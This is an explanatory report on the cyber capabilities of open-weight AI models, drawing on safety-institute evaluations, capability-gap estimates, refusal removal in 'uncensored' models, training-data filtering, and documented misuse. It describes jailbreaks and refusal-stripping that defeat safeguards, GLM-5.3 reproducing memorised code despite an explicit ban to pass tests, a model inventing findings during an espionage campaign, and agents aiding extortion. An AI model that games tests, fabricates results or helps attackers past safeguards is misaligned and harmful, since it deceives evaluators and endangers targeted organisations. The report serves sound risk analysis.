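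AISI then used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

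GLM-5.2 may have stalled because it lacked the security knowledge for the next step, or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI couldn't tell which from the record of steps completed. If it only lost track of the plan, a better harness or better notes might get the same model further. AISI also considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer ranges.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. These are AISI's estimates, based on each developer's advertised prices:

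| Model | One run of 100 million tokens on the range | One short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The right-hand column compares Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is the fairer comparison because a run can be cheap simply because it stalls early. On the range, DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models of its time. But on tasks it could do reliably, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed. An operator with their own hardware would pay for machines and electricity instead.

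AISI and CAISI updated their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two weeks after Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best hosted models had completed it in six or seven.

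With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. But an operator who can rerun the agent cheaply doesn't need a high rate. If each attempt had a 10% chance of working, at least one of ten would succeed about 65% of the time.

That calculation assumes that failure has no consequences, which is true on the range but usually false elsewhere, since a company that noticed the first failed attempt could close the opening before the second. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers built in a route for the attack, and the model starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it that initial access.

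The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a different set of 13 scenarios, based partly on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. The difference in scenarios doesn't easily explain such a wide gap, but it does make the exact ratio unreliable.

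AISI has since built harder ranges with stronger security measures. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), Moonshot AI's newest model matched a hosted model from June on three of these ranges. Neither model completed the hardest one. This partly answers the objection that open-weight models succeed only against undefended networks, though a simulated defence is hard to equate with a real security team.

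### Turning known flaws into working attacks

An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, up to being able to run any code on the target. The graders run each exploit to see what it does, so the model gets no credit for a plausible description alone.

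Kimi K3 scored 32% in July and never reached the final stage. The most capable hosted models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. At that point, open-weight models could make progress on exploits but couldn't complete them on this test.

That changed within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks for safety work. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the model on ExploitBench in October, and it reached the most advanced level on eight of the 41 flaws, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.2 had reached that level on none, and Claude Opus 4.8 on one.

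The institute nearly published the opposite conclusion, because in its first round GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. It changed three harness settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, and reran both GLM models with the same weights. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

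| Score for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | Points out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 0.61 |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 8.34 |
| Z.ai | about 8.70 |
| CAISI, best of three tries | about 9.8 |

A low score can therefore mean that the tester set up the harness badly. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, because users can keep changing the harness long after the test. High scores also need careful reading, because CAISI counted the best of three tries. A model with a 30% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in three tries about 66% of the time.

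Japan's institute estimated the cost of all 41 flaws at about $679, or $16.57 each, and the work took about 74 hours. It also noted that the test ran V8 on its own. A real browser has more layers of protection, so an exploit that works on V8 alone would not necessarily give an attacker control of someone's computer.

A test on a whole browser suggests that those protections are not always enough. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The exploits relied on flaws for which the developers had published fixes that had not yet reached users. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker also has to get victims to the right web page. For the same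 reason, a model can score high on exploits and low on complete scenarios, as GLM-5.3 did with three of 13.

### Memorised answers and broken rules

Some of these scores may reflect memorization. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another of Irregular's tests, in which researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what changed, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code.

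That test did not prohibit this. The researchers explicitly banned reproducing code from memory in separate tests, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did it and reached correct answers that way. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the memorised code is in the model's weights. Irregular had also seen hosted models use memorised code, so the problem doesn't necessarily inflate open-weight models' scores relative to those of hosted models.

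How much this inflates the risk depends on the target. The score may be fairly realistic for attacks on a popular open-source program, because an attacker's model would have the same memory of it, but it would be too high for attacks on a company's private software. ExploitBench has a related weakness because the software flaws it uses are public, and descriptions of them may have been in a model's training data.

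### Why estimates of the gap differ

Researchers usually express the capability gap in months. They find the first hosted model that did as well as a given open-weight model, then count the time between the two releases. In July, AISI put the gap in cyber capability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure came from the short tasks and the higher one from the cyber ranges.

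CAISI and Anthropic appear to disagree about GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could be due to chance. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems.

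Both claims can be right. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. A model that matched Mythos Preview only then would have been nearly five months behind, which is close to CAISI's estimate. "Almost as good as Mythos" sounds more alarming than "four months behind" mainly because Mythos Preview was a large advance.

The two organisations also measured different things. Anthropic's figure covers one skill that Z.ai had deliberately trained. CAISI's earlier reports combined several security tests into a single scale by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. A model that is unusually good at exploits gains less on a combined scale. Anthropic also sells hosted models that compete with Z.ai's and favours limits on releases like this one, so its choice of comparison deserves some scrutiny. But CAISI's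 own ExploitBench results don't contradict that comparison. GLM-5.3's 9.8 points are 61% of the total, and CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% in July. The figures can be used to rank the two models only if both count the best of three tries.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's own combined security scale and placed GLM-5.3 further behind than CAISI did. The gap in general ability looks smaller. Raschka used an index of overall performance and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

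| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber ability | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | 64 days at release |
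| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | Overall ability | 175 days at release |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | About 5 months |

The gap also depends on the date chosen. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. It shrinks suddenly when somebody publishes a stronger one. Raschka counts only hosted models that the public can use. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap with the most advanced AI may be longer than any of these figures.

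Companies with access to the best hosted models can use them to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model of similar ability. A model at the level of Claude Mythos 5 became downloadable about five months after the original appeared. It will take longer before a model that capable can run on a home computer, but an attacker who can afford to rent a server doesn't have to wait.

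## What "uncensored" means and how lasting safeguards are

A company that hosts a model protects it with several layers of safeguards, most of which are not included when someone downloads the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs screen what users ask and what the model answers. The provider also monitors accounts for signs of misuse and can ban users. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, call this approach defence in depth. Every layer has gaps, but a harmful request has to get past all the layers.

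Suppose refusal training fails to stop one harmful request in ten, and a filter on the answers also misses one in ten. If the failures are unrelated, only one request in a hundred gets past both. In practice they probably overlap, since a wording that gets past the refusal training may also get past the filter. If someone downloads the model and runs it without the filter, one harmful request in ten succeeds even if they haven't altered the model.

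| Layer | Where it works | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights | Stays, unless someone trains the material back in |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Stays until a modifier removes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | In separate programs | The operator can leave them out |
| Monitoring | On the provider's servers | Gone |
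| Account bans | On the provider's servers | There is no account to close |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | On the provider's servers | Existing copies don't change |

A developer can publish filters along with an open-weight model, but users can trivially disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The paper also compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have rolled back the larger gpt-oss model in the same way, as people were downloading it over 3 million times a month.

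Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company said that between those dates it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly delayed a release for safety reasons before. The screening and monitoring can protect the version that Z.ai hosts, but a downloaded copy of the model has only the refusal training.

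Even with all the layers in place, skilled attackers who get ten tries can bypass the safeguards of major models about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues. That is about 7% per try, if the tries are independent. An operator at home can keep trying indefinitely, without a provider who might notice the failed tries and close the account.

### Refusals that depend on the wording

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so its tests measured only the model's refusal training. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks did little to overcome these refusals, and the most effective one tended to make the answers less detailed. But the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working exploit without mentioning a victim.

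An operator who presents an attack as ordinary security work may therefore not need an uncensored model. This is hard for developers to fix because a company testing its own systems and a criminal breaking into them can need the same exploit, and the model can't reliably check who is asking. A model that refused all such work would be useless for the company's testing.

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's capability scores in the previous section with the model's refusal training active, so refusals could have lowered them. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked for refusals, so an uncensored copy would probably score about the same on this kind of work.

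GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic's researchers asked it outright to attack a critical system. But Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. These techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards".

That is a competitor's judgement, and the comparison with Claude is less direct than it sounds. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post on Anthropic's findings, lists the three techniques. One worked 64% of the time on GLM-5.3, and it was the only one that could be tried on Claude, which refused. The other two require access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. So most of the difference between the two models comes from who controls the computer the model runs on, and it doesn't show that Z.ai trained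 its model carelessly.

### What changes when someone removes the refusals

Someone with a model's weights can remove most of its refusals for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk, although Z.ai had spent two weeks on safety work beforehand.

Anthropic also made its own altered copy of GLM-5.3 to study the effect. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered copy refused 2% to 12%. The altered copy complied every time in the simulated attacks, and its score on science questions did not drop.

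The widest study of altered models is older and covers smaller models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on prompts about subjects such as fraud, violence and election disinformation. The altered models complied 74.1% of the time on average, compared with 18.8% for the unaltered ones. On requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), compliance rose from almost nothing in the unaltered models to over 75% in the altered ones.

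Model size made no clear difference to compliance. One of the most compliant models had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good home computer, and it complied more often than several much larger ones. Compliance varied widely among altered models, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so a model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse a fair number of requests.

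The study's design makes the exact size of the jump uncertain. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models but only five unaltered ones, so he could not compare most of the altered models with their own originals. One poorly safeguarded unaltered model complied with 41% of the prompts and raised its group's average; the other four averaged about 13%. Sokhansanj also counted garbled answers and errors as refusals. Altered models produced more of these, so part of the 26% counted as refusals for that group was malfunction.

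Another AI model graded the answers on whether they were direct and detailed, and counted vague answers as partial compliance. It did not test whether the instructions would work. Each tested model answered one prompt at a time, without tools, so the study measured uncensored chatbots, not agents.

It is less clear whether altered models lose ability. Sokhansanj concludes that people who modify models don't have to trade ability for compliance, but the study's only evidence is that errors rose fairly little. Anthropic's science questions are a better test, though they cover only one kind of ability in one model. Neither test involves a long job, where even a small loss of reliability at each step would add up.

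### How common altered models are

Most of the evidence on how many uncensored models exist comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Sokhansanj searched it for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (project pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. These made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time.

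The search terms also included "roleplay", which probably brought in models built for fiction or companionship that still refuse other requests. The search would have missed altered models whose pages used none of the terms. Many of the repositories seem to be the same model in another format, because several of the busiest accounts specialise in converting other people's models. The number of separately altered models is therefore probably well below 8,608.

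People had downloaded these models about 43 million times, excluding the tenth of the models for which Hugging Face gave no figures. By comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million downloads. Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because someone who starts a new rented server every day might download the same file hundreds of times, while someone who keeps it on a laptop needs to download it only once.

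The supply is concentrated in a few accounts. The top five accounted for 61% of the downloads and the top 20 for 86%, and one account hosted nearly a fifth of the repositories. The top accounts seem to belong mostly to individuals and small teams rather than companies.

The most common size for an altered model was about 8 billion parameters, which takes up roughly 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and fits on a mid-range graphics card. More than half the repositories contained files in a format designed for home computers. So a hobbyist could run the typical altered model of 2025, but it was far weaker than an altered GLM-5.3.

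In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska that the Department of Homeland Security supports, found that models altered this way now outnumbered those altered in other ways. The figure is lower than Sokhansanj's earlier count because it covers only one method, so it doesn't mean that altered models have become rarer.

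Part of the growth comes from software that automates the removal of refusals. The head of Alice, a company that tests models for AI developers, told NPR that this used to take a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but now someone with a cheap laptop can do it. Alice has a commercial interest in concern about AI safety, but the tenfold rise in the number of altered models fits its account.

### Who uses them, and for what

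Estimates of how many altered models exist are reasonable, but data on what people do with them is very poor. Nearly everything known about their use comes from what users choose to say, so any percentage given for criminal use is a guess.

| Use | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Analysing a real cyberattack | One documented case, with an open-weight model that need not have been uncensored |
| Catching criminals, simulating terrorist attacks | Statements by people in the field |
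| Fiction and role-play | Search terms on model pages; no count of users |
| Medical and legal questions | General complaints about over-refusal; no count |
| Pornography | Posts by several users |
| Terrorism and fraud | Isolated posts in chat rooms and forums |
| Images of child sexual abuse | Well documented, but for image models |

The best-documented lawful need is in security. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company's systems, using tens of thousands of automated actions. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, recounts that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but this did not work. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack data, which a provider's safeguards can easily mistake for a hacking attempt. Boudier advises security teams to have an open model ready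 on their own machines.

This is a good argument for having a model that no provider can block during an emergency, but a weaker one for removing refusals, because a model like GLM-5.2 will often do security work with its refusal training intact. Hugging Face also has an interest in people using open models.

Uncensored models have other lawful uses, though it is hard to measure how common they are. A novelist may want a murderer to sound convincing, and a nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal. Someone facing charges may want a frank explanation of the law they are accused of breaking. A hosted model might refuse any of these requests because of how they sound. Many people may then rephrase their questions, so we can't use the number of complaints about refusals to estimate how many people switch to an uncensored model.

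Some users object to the refusals on principle and may never ask a model for anything harmful. The developer of a program that removes refusals told NPR that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable. He argued that existing power structures will become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models.

The evidence that people abuse language models is mostly anecdotal. Several people on X said they had used altered models to generate pornography. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. On a cybercrime forum, one member wanted to make scam calls with AI, and another recommended a program that removes a model's refusals. These posts show interest in misuse, but people in such places exaggerate, and none establishes that a model contributed to a crime.

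The evidence is much stronger for images. Bengio and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These are usually small models that produce pictures and can't carry out tasks, so the finding is limited evidence about agents. But it does show that altered open-weight models are already a real problem.

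### A model that won't answer and a model that doesn't know

Refusal training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights. If a model learned from its training data how to make a poison, and its developer then trained it to decline questions about poisons, an uncensored copy can still give the recipe. If neither the recipe nor the chemistry behind it was in the training data, an uncensored copy would answer, but probably incorrectly.

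This is why some researchers want developers to filter the training data instead of relying on refusals. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons and made it harder to teach them the material later. In one experiment, led by the review's second author, O'Brien, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

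Filtering hasn't always worked. OpenAI's researchers found one version ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. It is hard to say why results differ, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much effort they put into filtering. A filter has to recognise dangerous material in many languages among trillions of tokens. A model may also be able to infer some of the removed information from the harmless texts that remain.

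The method seems to work for knowledge that spans a whole scientific field. It does little to prevent simple tendencies, such as using offensive language or complying with harmful requests, and it has also failed on some narrow scientific topics. Hacking is particularly difficult because a model learns to attack software from much the same material it uses to learn to write and repair it. The best available safeguard for open weights may therefore do the least to limit hacking, the ability that made GLM-5.3 alarming.

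Developers also have to filter the data before the main training begins. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through, and must then either release the model anyway or start again. Z.ai had already trained GLM-5.3 when it decided to hold back the weights, so two weeks would not have been enough to filter the data and retrain the model.

An agent can fill some gaps in its knowledge by finding a technical paper on the web. The model might still misunderstand the paper if it lacks the background, as a person would. Tests of filtered models therefore need to include a version with a search tool, since an operator would probably use the model that way.

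### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also try unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge it has already learned or to resist learning it again. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, and they call safeguards for open-weight models "immature" overall. In many cases, unlearning seems to have made the knowledge harder to reach without erasing it.

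Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive unlimited retraining, so they think the realistic aim is to make tampering require a lot of resources. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) addresses a related weakness. Defences against malicious retraining erode as the training continues, so a defence that holds in a short test may fail against longer retraining.

Making safeguards harder to remove helps less than it might seem to, because only one person or team has to succeed. If removing a model's refusals took a skilled team a month, most users could never do it themselves, but they could download the modified model once that team published it. Safeguards have to stop even the most capable person or team willing to share a modified model. The added difficulty could still give defenders some time.

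An advantage of filtering is that restoring the missing knowledge may require expertise for a subject like biological weapons, because a modifier has to find accurate material and train the model on it. Removing refusals doesn't require that expertise, since the model already has the knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about how to test these defences. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because each study chooses its own attacks and its own measure of success. A defence can look strong because its designers tested it against weak attacks. TamperBench tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering so that the results are comparable.

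Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. For example, the hospital from the first section might train its private model on thousands of discharge letters to improve its summaries, and end up with a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests from staff. The quality of the summaries wouldn't reveal this, so the hospital would have to test the refusals again after every round of training.

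## Whether an agent lets one person do the work of a team

The household's agent saves a parent perhaps an hour a week. Regulators worry about a much larger effect, that an agent could let one person do the work of a team. This has happened in a few cases, mostly on jobs done entirely on a computer, with results that are easy to check. In ordinary software development, the best studies find that the amount of finished work has at most doubled. In laboratory work, the most realistic trial with beginners found no clear benefit.

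Amplification is the ratio of what a person achieves with an agent to what they achieve without it in the same hours. A translator who used to finish two manuals a month and now finishes six of the same quality has an amplification of three. To match a team of five, a person needs an amplification of about five, or slightly less, because teams lose time to meetings and handovers.

The ratio is meaningless when someone couldn't have done the job without the agent, because it requires dividing by zero. For beginners, it is more useful to compare how often they succeed with and without an agent.

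### Four kinds of amplification

An agent can do in minutes what would take its operator days. It can also do work the operator never learned to do, such as writing a working stock-keeping program for a shopkeeper who can't program.

For crime, the range of tasks an agent can help with may matter more than its speed, because the work is often divided among specialists. Some people sell access to company networks, for example, while others move the money. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't limited by any single task, so a private agent that helps with many tasks could change it a great deal.

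An operator can also run several agents at once, and Saxe imagines criminals managing teams of hacking agents. Finally, an agent can work through the night, and if it has memory, it can resume the same project the next week.

Running the agent locally makes most of this harder. The best hosted models are stronger, which helps with both speed and breadth. A provider can run fifty copies of a model at once, while a single workstation has to divide its capacity among them. Running locally affects persistence least, since even a slow machine can work all night. An uncensored local model does free someone planning a crime from refusals and account bans.

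### The part left to people

Most jobs include some work that an agent can't do. A formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much this matters:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work the agent takes over, measured by the time a person would have spent on it, and s is how many times faster the agent does that share. If an agent does 80% of a 40-hour job 50 times faster than a person would, the person still has 8 hours of work and the agent takes about 40 minutes. The job now takes 8.64 hours, a total speed-up of about 4.6 times.

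| Share automated (f) | Hours left to the person, out of 40 | Speed-up if s = 50 | Speed-up if the agent is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 33.6 | 100 |

The work left to people limits the overall speedup. With 80% of the work automated, making the agent another ten times faster would raise the overall speedup only from 4.6 times to just under 5. Automating 95% of the work instead would triple the original speedup.

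The operator also has to explain the job and check the result, which is extra work. If this takes a tenth of the original time, the speed-up at 95% falls from 14.5 to 5.9. An operator who skips the checking keeps the higher speed-up but may not notice that the work is wrong.

The formula assumes that the person waits while the agent works. With a slow model at home, s might be only 1, meaning the agent takes as long as a person would, and the formula then gives no speed-up. But at 80% automation the operator spends only 8 hours on the job and can use the other 32 to start four more like it. If the hardware can run all the agents at once, one person gets through five jobs in the time one used to take. Slow hardware therefore limits an operator less than the formula implies, as long as the jobs aren't urgent.

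### What programmers have gained

The best evidence on lawful work comes from programmers, who have used agents more than most people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The study counted the pull requests they submitted for review.

The company came close to its target in April 2026, ten months after announcing it. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first started using AI, then kept rising as they gained experience with it. After strictly controlling for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the researchers attributed a rise of about 50% to AI. Senior and junior developers gained about equally. The gains were largest in newer projects and barely visible in old ones.

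By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, but output had only doubled. Under Amdahl's formula, output doubles if an agent does half the work instantly. Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, and someone still has to decide what to build and whether to accept the result.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, so quality may have held up. The researchers see this company as a favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools. The exact effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using the tools.

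In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier, and measured the effect at each stage from writing code to publishing a finished version.

| What they counted | Output after adopting all the AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
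| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. By Amdahl's formula, an agent that did 23% of the work instantly would produce the same 30% gain. Demirer and colleagues also estimated that AI output is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. Someone with ten times as much code still needs time to test and integrate it.

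The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not, and the share of apps that attracted almost no users went up. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

People who automate heavily also seem to get less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the figure fell below 30%. Their figure was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so they already got less review than others.

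All these developers had lawful jobs, and most used hosted models. A criminal can skip some of the steps that slow a company down. Nobody has to review a scam message before it goes out, and a criminal may be satisfied if one in a thousand works. People could therefore be left with a smaller share of the work in some kinds of crime than in business.

### Two factoring records

RSA is a widely used encryption method that relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Researchers have competed since 1991 to factor a published list of such numbers. In February 2020 a team of six set a record by factoring an 829-bit number. They used machines in several countries, and the computation took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core.

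The record then fell twice in September 2026, each time to one person. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September. Accounts of Lu's method conflicted at first. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asked whether it took just "good old pencil and paper", while kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited graphics processors and AI agents. Stephen Weis, in *RSA-896* (2026), reported factoring an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September. Weis works at Anthropic and used idle processors, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

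This is the clearest lawful example of one person doing a team's work, but Lu and Weis's agents adapted open-source software that specialists had built over many years. The computing was also far beyond most private budgets. By one estimate, a single record required the equivalent of about 4,900 days on one graphics processor, worth about $400,000 at market prices.

The task also suits an agent unusually well because its answer is easier to check than the results of most jobs. Anyone can do so by multiplying two numbers, so the operator doesn't have to follow every step of the work.

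An agent that speeds up a person's programming doesn't increase their computing power by the same amount. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the minimum size experts now recommend, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring Lu's number. Even if an agent made Lu a thousand times more productive, Lu still couldn't break that key unless the agent found a much better method.

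### How much attention an agent needs

An agent may require little of an expert's attention. Vonk describes a session from Anthropic's work with GLM-5.3 in which one researcher had the model work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, but spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developers.

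In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit. The model ran for eight hours and needed 20 minutes of human attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

One person could in principle oversee 24 such runs in an eight-hour day, at 20 minutes each. But we don't know how much more the model let the researchers do, because nobody timed them doing the same jobs without it. They were also specialists who knew which target to choose and when to step in. We also can't tell from two successful sessions how many others failed.

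Another expert had a much harder time with a hosted model. In VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, a researcher describes a model that got stuck, lost track of what it was doing and guessed. The exploit worked against an outdated version of Chrome's code. The agent was fast, but the researcher had to guide or repair its work at nearly every stage.

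### Documented misuse

Anthropic, Gambit Security and Amazon's security team have published the best-known cases of criminals and spies using agents. Anthropic reported an extortion campaign in August 2025 and an espionage campaign that November. In February 2026, Gambit described thefts from Mexican government agencies, and Amazon described attacks on firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a company's network.

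| Case | Who did it | Model | What the AI did | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Apparently one person | Hosted (Claude) | Helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen data and drafted ransom notes | Anthropic closed the accounts, but only after the thefts |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | Hosted (Claude) | 80–90% of the hands-on work | The model invented some findings; only a few break-ins succeeded; Anthropic closed the accounts |
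| Thefts from Mexican agencies, from December 2025 | Apparently one person | Hosted (mainly Claude) | Planned steps and wrote programs | The model refused some requests; Anthropic closed the accounts |
| Attacks on over 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries, early 2026 | One person or a small group | Hosted, from several companies | Planned the attacks and wrote the tools | The attackers gave up on well-protected networks |

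The extortion and firewall cases come closest to showing that an agent lets one person do the work of a team. Anthropic wrote that the extortion would otherwise have required a team of operators. Amazon judged that the firewall attackers had limited skills and that an operation of that size would once have needed a larger and more skilled group. These are informed opinions, but neither company could measure what the same people would have managed without AI. Concern about such attacks also helps both companies sell some of their products.

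Several Mexican agencies disputed that anyone had broken into their systems, so the extent of that theft is uncertain.

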